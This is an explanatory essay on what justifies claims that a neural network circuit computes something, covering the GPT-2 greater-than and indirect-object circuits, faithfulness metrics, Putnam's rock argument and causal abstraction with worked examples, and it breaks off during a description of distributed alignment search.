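# What It Takes to Justify a Claim About What a Neural Network Circuit Computes

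## What a claim about a circuit says

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down what the finished network does with them. Researchers therefore pick a behaviour, examine and alter the network's internals to find the parts responsible for it, and describe what those parts do. The description often takes the form "this part computes X", where X might be addition, or whether one date is later than another. Interpretability researchers and philosophers of computation disagree about what such a sentence asserts and what evidence would justify it.

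### Networks, circuits and two experiments

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. On the way from input to output it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token position carries a running list of activations, the residual stream, up through a stack of layers. Attention heads copy information from one position to another. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at a single position. Both read from the residual stream and add their results back to it, so that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, can write the state after layer L as a plain sum (leaving out some rescaling steps):

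state after layer L = input embedding + everything the attention heads of layers 1 to L added + everything the MLPs of layers 1 to L added

The network's computational graph is a diagram of these components, with an arrow wherever one component's output feeds into another's input. A circuit is a subgraph, or subset of these components and connections, that researchers believe is responsible for a given behaviour.

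Researchers can see from activations what information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. To find out what a component contributes, they intervene on it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains this method with an idea of cause from the philosophy of science, in which one variable directly causes another if some change to the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed.

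Researchers rely mainly on two interventions. In an ablation, the researcher switches a component off, for instance by setting its output to zero, and checks whether the behaviour persists. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the researcher runs the network on a second input, records a component's value, and inserts that value into a run on the first input. If the output shifts towards what the second input calls for, the component was carrying information that distinguishes the two inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that an interchange intervention inserts only values that some actual input produces. An ablation to zero may put the network in a state that it would never reach by itself.

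### The greater-than circuit

A small and much-reused example comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, which is tiny by present standards. Given the words "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model has to supply two more digits, and any number above 32 makes sense. Hanna and colleagues generated 10,000 such sentences from 120 nouns ("war", "dynasty", "pilgrimage") and start years ending in 02 to 98. Writing YY for the last two digits of the start year, they scored the model by

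probability difference = total probability of endings above YY − total probability of endings at or below YY

which runs from −100% to 100%. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%.

To find the components responsible, they used path patching, a refinement of the interchange intervention that changes what one component sends along a chosen route and leaves its other outgoing connections alone. The second input was always the same sentence with the start year changed to end in 01. Nearly every two-digit number exceeds 01, so a component that receives the "01" sentence will raise the probability of years that are too early for the original sentence. The search found the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 and seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9.

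The next test covered the whole circuit. When the real sentence could reach the output only through the circuit, and the rest of the network received the "01" sentence, the score was 72.7%, nearly nine tenths of the original. Swapping the two inputs lowered the score to −36.6%, which means the model put more probability on impossible end years than on possible ones.

Hanna and colleagues also examined what each part contributes by translating its output into the tokens it makes more or less likely. The attention heads' output spikes at the start year. MLPs 9 and 10 make the years after the start year more likely, and MLP 11 does this for roughly the first fifty of those years. MLP 8 shows no such pattern and affects the prediction mostly through the other three MLPs. Within MLP 10, none of the 3,072 neurons separates later from earlier years by itself, but the sum of the ten most important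 neurons roughly does.

### Three claims of rising strength

A researcher with these results in hand could assert any of the following.

- **Reproduction:** on sentences of this form, the circuit alone gives nearly the outputs that the whole network gives.
- **Procedure:** the circuit arrives at those outputs by particular steps. The heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs compare the candidate endings with it and raise the larger ones.
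- **Relation:** the circuit computes "later than", a relation among years.

The reproduction claim can be true even if the procedure claim is false. The test set has 97 possible start years, so a table with 97 rows, each listing the endings to raise for one start year, would yield the same outputs without comparing magnitudes. Hanna and colleagues raise this possibility and do not rule it out. They also found that the activations for different start years lie in numerical order along a curve, which is one sign of something more like arithmetic. But GPT-2 may make little use of this ordering. When they removed the dimensions in which it appears, performance hardly changed, and a separate method that erases all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' outputs only lowered the score to 64.7%. They conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and general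 mathematical ability.

Matching outputs may not even be enough to determine which parts belong to the circuit. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a search method that treats each connection separately at each word position. On the same task and model, it finds circuits that match the full network about as closely as those from a position-blind search, but with far fewer connections. The smaller circuits may just be trimmed versions of the larger ones, but output agreement can't establish that either. The claim that a circuit reproduces the model's behavior also holds only for the prompts tested. On a bare list of rising years ("1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17"), the original circuit recovered 67.8% of the model's performance, and adding one MLP and two heads raised this to 90.3%.

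Even if the MLPs do compare, the relation claim could still be false, because they may compare numbers in general rather than years. Hanna and colleagues tried the prompt "The <noun> lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7". Years BC count down, so a later year has a smaller number, but GPT-2 small still favoured larger numbers, through the same circuit. They also tried a prompt with no dates, "The price of that <luxury good> ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17", and the circuit alone recovered 88.9% of the model's performance. The description "raises numbers above the number it receives" fits the wars, the BC dates and the prices, whereas "computes later than" fits only the wars. The war prompts can't be used to tell the two descriptions apart, because within one century AD the later year always has the larger number.

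A third odd prompt, "The <noun> ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-2 again gives a number larger than YY, which is wrong because the start year should be earlier than the end year. But the circuit has still computed its usual relation, "later than YY", so the fault may lie in whatever activates the circuit on this prompt.

A defender of the relation claim could answer the BC case by comparing the circuit to a cash register, which computes a bill even though the same machine would also add up apples. Perhaps the circuit likewise computes "later than" when its inputs are years AD, and something else when they are prices. Whether this reply works depends on what computing a relation requires, which the experiments do not establish.

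Later work tends to drop these distinctions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses the GPT-2 circuit as a reference answer for testing automated researchers, and its table labels MLPs 8 to 11 the "Greater-Than Computer", components that "implement the mathematical comparison operation". This repeats the procedure claim without the lookup-table caveat. The paper also describes MLP 8 as directly raising the later years, a pattern that Hanna and colleagues looked for in MLP 8 and did not find.

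### Marr's levels

The usual vocabulary for sorting such claims comes from the vision neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), he held that an information-processing system needs to be explained at three levels. The computational level specifies the task. The algorithmic level specifies the representations and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The implementational level describes how physical parts carry out those steps.

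Marr asked two questions at the computational level: what a system computes, and why that is the right thing to compute for its task. People often reduce this level to the input-output map, the pairing of inputs with outputs, which Shagrir and Bechtel argue in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* leaves out the second question. Their main example is depth vision. An object's image falls on slightly different places in the two eyes, and the visual system has to match points in one image with points in the other before it can use the difference. Four points in each image allow sixteen pairings, of which four are correct. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio answered the "what" question with a mathematical function that matches each point with at most one point in the other image and has the displacement between matched points change smoothly almost everywhere. They answered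 the "why" question with facts about the physical world: a point on a surface is in one place at a time, and the surfaces of objects are mostly smooth. In a world of spiky objects, the same function would not produce correct matches, even if the brain computed it faithfully.

The same distinction applies to the greater-than circuit. On the tested prompts, it computes a function from a two-digit number to a set of probabilities that favour larger numbers. This function is good for finishing sentences about wars because of two facts outside GPT-2: wars end after they begin, and later years have higher numbers. Years BC count down instead, so the same function gives wrong answers for them.

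The three claims therefore do not correspond one-to-one with the three levels. The reproduction claim covers part of the "what", the input-output map on tested prompts. The procedure claim belongs to the algorithmic level. The relation claim belongs to the computational level and includes the "why", because it is about years, whereas GPT-2 contains only tokens and activations. Below, "task relation" means a relation among the things the task is about, such as years.

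### What makes a claim true and what entitles anyone to make it

Whether GPT-2's MLPs use a lookup table or compare magnitudes is a fact about the model that doesn't depend on what researchers know. Researchers need evidence to justify claiming either. A lucky guess can be true without being justified, and a careful, justified inference can still be false. Researchers therefore need more than an account of what it means to compute "later than" to find out whether a circuit does it.

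Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, match claims to the evidence they need, using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observations support claims that two things go together. Interventions support claims about how a given edit changes a given output measure, averaged over the prompts tested. Claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt, under an edit nobody made, need more than either. By this standard, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) is properly cautious. It takes three newer models of about a billion parameters, all nearly perfect on the greater-than task, ranks their attention heads by how strongly they attend to the start year, and treats the top ones only as candidates. The 72.7% and −36.6% reported by Hanna and colleagues are one rung higher, because they are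 the effects of an intervention. They come from one kind of swap on one kind of sentence, so they support the reproduction claim well but give little support to the other two.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that "validation is not identification." A high validation score shows that an explanation is consistent with the network. Concluding that the proposed mechanism is the real one requires further assumptions, such as that the circuit contains every causal route to the behaviour and that the swap did not activate a dormant parallel route. Lin and Liu found no section stating such assumptions in ten well-known interpretability papers, and they judged that five offered a validation score instead. They chose the ten papers by hand, and the coders in their follow-up on thirty papers worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed a section on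 assumptions. The counts are therefore only suggestive, but the logical argument does not depend on them.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit. It calls for evidence that the circuit is sufficient, necessary and small, that it holds up on fresh data and against null baselines, and that it stays the same across random seeds. Even if a circuit met all these criteria, we might still not know whether its MLPs compare numbers or look them up, or whether the numbers are years.

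### The rival answers

People who accept all the measurements on the greater-than circuit can still disagree about whether it computes "later than", because they hold different views of what would make that true. The most permissive view is that a circuit computes whatever function its input-output map fits, regardless of the steps in between. A stricter view, known as causal abstraction, requires the internal steps to match those of an algorithm, so that intervening on a step in the algorithm and on the corresponding part of the network has matching effects. Others require the input-output map to mirror a relation among the things that the circuit's states represent, which Oron Shagrir calls modelling. Their opponents hold that the mechanism alone determines what a system computes, whatever its states represent.

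Another, more practical view is that a claim about computation must help predict new cases. Geiger and colleagues think questions about computation and representation are best pursued in connection with generalisation and prediction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, would judge ways of dividing up a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Someone who took "GPT-2 computes later than" as a prediction would have wrongly expected smaller numbers on the BC prompt.

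## The view that fitting the input-output map is enough

In mathematics, a function is just a set of input-output pairs, so two procedures that yield the same pairs compute the same function. Computing addition only means giving the right sum for every pair of numbers, which an abacus and a pocket calculator both do by very different steps. Likewise, whether GPT-2's greater-than circuit uses a lookup table or compares magnitudes is a question about how it computes its function, not which function it computes.

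The view suits people who use networks. Someone who fills in a tax return with a language model loses money if the figures are wrong, but not if the model reaches the right figures in a strange way. Researchers can also measure and compare how well circuits fit without first agreeing on what an algorithm or a representation is.

Philosophers have defended a closely related view as a general theory of physical computation. This view, the simple mapping account, holds that a system performs a computation if some mapping pairs the system's states with the computation's states so that their steps correspond. Geiger and colleagues cite 1967 work by the philosopher Hilary Putnam as an early example. The account covers internal states as well as outputs, but it accepts any such mapping, and Putnam later argued that including internal states therefore rules out almost nothing.

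Interpretability researchers rarely state this view, but they often work as if it were true, choosing circuits by their scores. In *MechRL*, for example, Khadka (2026) trained a software agent to delete connections from GPT-2 small's computational graph, which has roughly 32,000. The agent earns reward for deleting connections and loses reward if the remaining circuit's outputs drift too far from the full network's. Khadka states that this automates only the search for a circuit, not the interpretation of what its components compute.

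### Scoring a circuit

A network's accuracy is its fit to the right answers. A circuit's faithfulness is its fit to the whole network, mistakes included. Khadka measures faithfulness by comparing the probabilities that the circuit and the network give to the next token:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

f = 1 − KL / KL with every connection cut

In a version that takes the network as the reference, p is the network's probability for a token and q is the circuit's. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two agree on every token. Normalizing against the value for an empty circuit puts the score on a common scale, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than having no circuit.

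Suppose only two names are possible and the network gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%. The empty circuit gives each 50%, for a KL of 0.368. A circuit that gives Mary 80% has a KL of 0.037, so f = 1 − 0.037/0.368 = 0.90. If Mary is the right answer, a circuit that gives Mary 97% does better at the task than the network, but its KL is 0.053, so its f is only 0.86.

Quite different circuits can get similarly high scores. For choosing the pronoun that completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", Khadka's agent first returned a circuit of 628 connections that scored 0.997, and after a little more training it returned one of 390 connections that scored 0.995. Khadka also warns that a high score can be an artefact of the reward, and so adds further checks. On behaviours the agent had not trained on, removing the circuit eliminated almost all of the behaviour, and random circuits of the same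 size scored zero. The scores come from only twenty pairs of prompts per behaviour.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure that finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. They assign each step to a group of attention heads. Duplicate token heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads steer attention away from it, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit has 26 heads, including some supporting groups.

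They measured performance by the logit difference, the network's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one, before conversion into probabilities. To switch off a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences of the same form containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name to output but keeps the information that a name should come next. The full network's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit retained 87% of the performance. They left all the MLPs running. In a separate test, knocking out every MLP after the first made the network unable to do the task, so the 26 heads don't do the task alone.

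Wang and colleagues did not think that faithfulness was enough. If a network contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer when either works, one circuit alone would be perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentioned only that one would leave out half the mechanism. Something similar happens in GPT-2. When the researchers knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

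They therefore added two criteria. Writing F for the average logit difference, C for the circuit, M for the full network and K for a set of heads to knock out:

- **Completeness:** for every K inside C, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K).
- **Minimality:** for every head v in C, there should be some K such that removing v as well as K changes F(C without K) substantially.

Every head passed the minimality test, although the least important ones contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. In the completeness test, the circuit and the network stayed close when the researchers chose K at random or removed one whole group of heads. But when they searched for the worst K, they found sets that separated the two by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

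They also built a naive circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its shortfall was only 0.1, so it matched the network's average better than the full circuit did, and someone who judged by fit alone would have preferred it. Random knockouts showed that it was incomplete, though the search for the worst K gave similarly bad results for both circuits. These completeness tests compare outputs after researchers have altered the network's insides, and the intact network's input-output map contains no information about those outputs. A defender of the view could call completeness a kind of fit because it compares outputs, but testing it takes more than fitting that map.

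### Comparing circuits with chance

A score of 87% means little without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. An ideal circuit, they propose, preserves the network's performance, contains everything the network uses for the task, and has no superfluous connections. They test these properties as follows:

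- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit should outscore the full network about half the time, give or take ten percentage points.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full network's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing a useless one. For comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those.

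They applied the tests to six circuits. Two come from Tracr, a program that compiles hand-written code into a transformer's weights, so the right circuit is known in advance. The induction circuit continues repeated text, such as "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The greater-than circuit is a simplified version of the one Hanna and colleagues found.

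| Circuit | Inputs on which it outscored the network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | none (identical by design) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |
| Indirect object | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. According to its main results, the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. According to its appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits pass, and fewer than half of the docstring connections differ significantly from the random ones.

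The equivalence test counts how often a circuit outperforms the full model but ignores by how much. A circuit that does slightly worse on every input therefore fails, while one that does slightly better on half the inputs and far worse on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers found no significant discrepancy, and they did not measure how often these tests miss a real one.

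In a more forgiving test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with random circuits of various sizes. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network, so chance does not explain their scores. Neither circuit is minimal, though, since about half the connections in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

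### What to put in place of the missing parts

Shi and colleagues report a puzzling result: for the greater-than and indirect-object tasks, knocking out the entire network did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when they replaced activations with values from a similar sentence, but not when they set them to zero. The measured importance of a circuit therefore depended on how they removed it.

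Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied this dependence in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same procedure. They re-scored the indirect-object circuit by the percentage of the network's logit difference that it recovers. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Inserting values from one particular sentence, instead of an average over many, tended to lower it, and so did ablating at every word position instead of only those that the circuit leaves out. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which specifies particular connections at particular positions, gave a median score well above 100%.

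The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 0.5), or 89%. Dividing first gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores. They also found that scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the network on average but not on many single sentences.

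Some of these choices have a right answer. If a researcher claims that particular connections form the circuit, the test should cut connections. Other choices change what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues show this with a small compiled network that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about word position, which is the same for every input. That connection counts as part of the circuit if the test sets it to zero, which destroys the information, but not if the test inserts its value from another input, which changes nothing. Three automatic search methods had failed to recover the supposedly correct circuit for this network, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it.

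This is a difficulty for anyone who says that a circuit computes whatever its input-output map fits. Unlike the whole network, a subgraph has no input-output map until somebody decides what its missing connections should carry. The defender can answer that the score has a definite meaning once researchers state their choice, as Miller and colleagues recommend. But the score then applies to the circuit together with that choice.

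### A proof that covers every input

For a whole network, the view can rest on a proof, which is much stronger evidence than a test score. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove lower limits on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLPs, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

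Each proof consists of a calculation that takes the network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this kind, the number can't exceed the true accuracy. The simplest calculation runs the network on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) inputs. It gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and soon becomes impossible for longer inputs.

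To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues examined how the networks work. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. They showed that, for networks with this architecture, it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network gets the relevant sequences of this kind right, it must also get the more varied ones right. This reduced the computation to about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. Even shorter proofs, which took about 2²¹ operations, also used the finding about attention. These proofs assume the worst possible values for whatever the explanation leaves out, and the best of them guaranteed an accuracy of about 70%.

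Such a proof removes a doubt that no test score can, because it covers every input in the stated range, including those nobody ran. It also doesn't depend on a choice of ablation. It still requires precise definitions of success and the range of inputs. The networks were also tiny, and Gross and colleagues found that worst-case errors compound from one component to the next until the guarantee is useless, even when the actual errors are small.

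A proof of accuracy does not show which procedure a network follows. A lookup table with 64⁴ rows would get a perfect score on the exhaustive check, which uses no information about the network's internals.

The length of the proof carries some information about the mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade mechanistic explanations, treating a tighter guarantee as a sign of accuracy and a shorter proof as a sign of simplicity. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that matched the simplified account of attention more closely. But a poor guarantee may also reflect a clumsy proof. For the same 151 networks, leaving out one algebraic trick lowered the guarantee from 70% to 35%. Grading explanations by proof length also relies on more than the input-output map,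 because two networks with identical maps can differ in how short a proof they allow.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The simple mapping account promises to say more about the inside of a system, since it pairs internal states with the states of a computation. Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that this promise is empty. As Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, reports, Putnam's conclusion was that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. The construction, for a rock, goes as follows:

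1. Pick an automaton and one of its runs. Suppose it has two states, A and B, and alternates between them, so that over seven minutes it goes A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
2. Record the rock's complete physical condition during each of the same seven minutes. Outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so no condition ever recurs. Label the conditions r1 to r7.
3. Define "the rock is in state A" as "the rock is in r1, r3, r5 or r7", and "the rock is in state B" as "the rock is in r2, r4 or r6".
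4. Compare the two records. Each time the automaton moves from A to B, so does the rock, and each time the automaton moves back, the rock does too. By the simple mapping account, the rock has performed the computation.

The same steps work for any other automaton and any other object in place of the rock. A longer program needs a longer list of conditions. The philosopher John Searle made a similar claim in 1992, that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar.

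Requiring a system to have the right inputs and outputs weakens Putnam's conclusion. A rock does not receive a start year and return probabilities, so it doesn't have the greater-than circuit's input-output map. The weaker conclusion, which Putnam also drew, is that anything with the right input-output map implements every automaton that has this map. On that reading, GPT-2 both uses the lookup table and compares magnitudes, provided that both procedures give its outputs. A strict defender of the input-output view may accept this, because they never claimed there was a further fact about the steps. Anyone who wants the mapping to determine the procedure has to restrict which mappings count.

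David Chalmers proposed such restrictions in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock did on one occasion, while an automaton's rule also determines what would happen from states that never occurred and on inputs never given. If something had jolted the rock in the third minute, it would have been in a condition outside the list, and Putnam's definitions don't determine what should follow. Chalmers therefore requires the mapping to hold counterfactually, for all the states and inputs that the rule covers.

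That requirement is too weak by itself. Suppose an object contains a reliable clock and a dial with many settings. The clock enters a new state at every moment, whatever happens around it, and each dial setting gives a separate series of combined states. We can then assign a series to every possible starting state of an automaton without inputs, and all the "if" statements come out true. Chalmers concedes that such an object would implement any automaton of this kind.

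Chalmers's remedy is to give the automaton's states an internal structure. In a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of values, and a rule determines how each value depends on the others. To implement it, a system must have a separate part for each value, and those parts must affect one another according to that rule. An automaton with ten on/off values has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A loose mapping needs only 1,024 labels for conditions of the whole object, but Chalmers's version needs ten distinct parts that would interact correctly from each of the 1,024 combinations, including those that never occur, and a rock is very unlikely to meet that condition by accident.

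Mark Bishop objects in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) that appealing to counterfactuals doesn't rescue the theory that mental states are computational states. He defends a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a limited time, every open system implements the trace that an automaton leaves while executing a program. He argues that if a mind depends on what actually happens in a system, transitions that never took place should make no difference to it. Whether or not he is right about minds, his argument has little force against the use of counterfactuals in interpretability, because a researcher who says that a circuit compares years is making a claim about start years that the circuit has not yet received.

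Chalmers's conditions also explain how two networks with the same input-output map could compute in different ways. A comparison procedure has one part that holds the start year and another that holds the candidate ending, and its output depends on both, whereas a lookup table has no such parts. But it is still difficult to say what counts as a part. In GPT-2's MLP 10, no single neuron separates later from earlier years, so a researcher has to choose which combinations of neurons to treat as one part. A theorem from 2025 shows that without limits on this choice, almost any network can be mapped to any algorithm.

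## The view that the internal steps must match an algorithm

Interpretability researchers can test something much like Chalmers's conditions on a neural network. They write down an algorithm with explicit intermediate steps, pick out the part of the network that supposedly performs each step, and change the result of one step in both the algorithm and the network. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, both should then give the same answer. The theory behind these tests is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set it out at length in *Causal Abstraction* and treat ablation, activation patching and many other methods as special cases.

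### Intervening and translating

The theory describes both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each that determines its value from the values of other variables. In a network, the variables are the activations, and the weights determine the rules. To run a model, we set its inputs and apply the rules in order until every variable has a value.

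An intervention overrides a rule. The simplest kind sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and leaves the model's other rules unchanged.

Two maps connect a network L to an algorithm H. The first, τ, translates a complete state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The second, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

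τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

To get the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. To get the right side, we translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. The two results must be equal. Setting the inputs counts as an intervention, so the network and the algorithm must agree on ordinary inputs. They must also agree on what would happen if an intermediate step had come out differently.

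Researchers mostly use a special case called constructive abstraction. They sort the network's activations into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, and ignore activations that belong to no group. For each group, they specify a function that maps its activations to a value of the corresponding variable. The groups and functions together make up the alignment map.

### A network small enough to check by hand

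Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and no otherwise. Psychologists use the task to test abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

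An obvious algorithm takes three steps. With four inputs A1 to A4, each 0 or 1:

B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0

B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0

The network has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and one output. Every unit after the inputs computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. In the weight matrices below, each column holds the incoming weights of one unit.

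```
       W1                  W2              W3
 1  -1   0   0       1  -1   1   0        1
-1   1   0   0       1  -1   1   0        1
 0   0   1  -1      -1   1   0   1       -0.99
 0   0  -1   1      -1   1   0   1       -0.99
```

The first hidden layer therefore contains ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x4) and ReLU(x4 − x3). Write d1 for the sum of the first two units and d2 for the sum of the last two. With inputs of 0 and 1, d1 is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and d2 does the same for the second pair. The second layer contains ReLU(d1 − d2), ReLU(d2 − d1), d1 and d2, and the output is

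y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99·d1 − 0.99·d2)

The network answers yes if y is zero and no if y is positive. The last two weights have to be negative. If they were +0.99, two mismatching pairs would give y = 0 + 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer no. With −0.99, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into zero, so the answer is yes. A larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* has minus signs in the same place.

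The alignment map pairs B1 with the first two hidden units and B2 with the next two. It assigns each variable the value "match" when the two units in its group are equal. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

An interchange intervention uses a base input, which the network processes, and a source input, which supplies the inserted value. In this example, the base is (1, 0, 1, 1), whose first pair differs and second pair matches, and the source is (0, 0, 1, 0), whose first pair matches and second pair differs. We run the network on the base again, but with the first two hidden units set to the values they had on the source.

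| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | y | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | B1 = 0, B2 = 1: no |
| Source | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | B1 = 1, B2 = 0: no |
| Base, with the first pair's units from the source | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | B1 = 1, B2 = 1: yes |

Both ordinary runs output no, so the swap can't have produced a yes by copying the source's answer. It inserted the information that the first pair matches, and the network combined this with the base's second pair. The network agrees with the algorithm on all 256 combinations of base and source (16 possible inputs for each), because the first pair affects its output only through d1.

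The agreement covers only hidden values that some input can produce. Suppose a researcher sets the first two units to 1. They are equal, so the alignment map assigns them the value "match", but d1 is 2. If the second pair matches, y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network outputs no, while the algorithm outputs yes. No input of zeros and ones sets both units to 1, so an interchange intervention never creates this state.

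### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely satisfy the condition perfectly, so researchers measure how often it holds:

interchange-intervention accuracy = interchange interventions after which network and algorithm give the same answer / interchange interventions tried

If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the measure is just how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

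The score needs a baseline because, in the hierarchical equality task with random inputs of 0 and 1, aligning B1 with a part of the network that has no effect still scores 50%. Swapping that part never changes the network's answer to the base input. The algorithm also predicts no change whenever the base and source agree on whether the first pair is equal, which happens half the time.

A score just short of 100% also needs interpreting. If a network treats one mismatching pair as a match, then strictly speaking it implements a different algorithm that includes that exception. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the simpler, slightly inaccurate algorithm may still explain the network better.

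### Finding the steps in a trained network

In the hand-made network, each step has its own units. Training seldom produces such a tidy arrangement. Networks trained by gradient descent, which reduces errors through many small adjustments to the weights, tend to spread a piece of information over many units and to use each unit for several purposes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network how this can hide a step. The network reports whether two inputs are both 1:

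h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

answer yes if h1 + h2 > 1.8

The network is right on all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores the first input as V1 and the second as V2, and answers yes if both are 1. Suppose we align V1 with h1 and V2 with h2, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the base's V1 with the source's gives V1 = 1 and V2 = 1, so the algorithm answers yes. In the network, h1 from the source is 0.60 and h2 from the base is 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the network answers no, and the test fails.

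But h1 and h2 are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden values back, the base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating this forward again gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, which add to 1.88, and the network outputs yes. The network did store the first input separately, but along a direction that combines both units.

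In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search finds one as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many dimensions to reserve for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Run a base and a source, rotate the layer's activations for both, swap the reserved dimensions, and rotate back.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its answer with the algorithm's answer after the matching swap.
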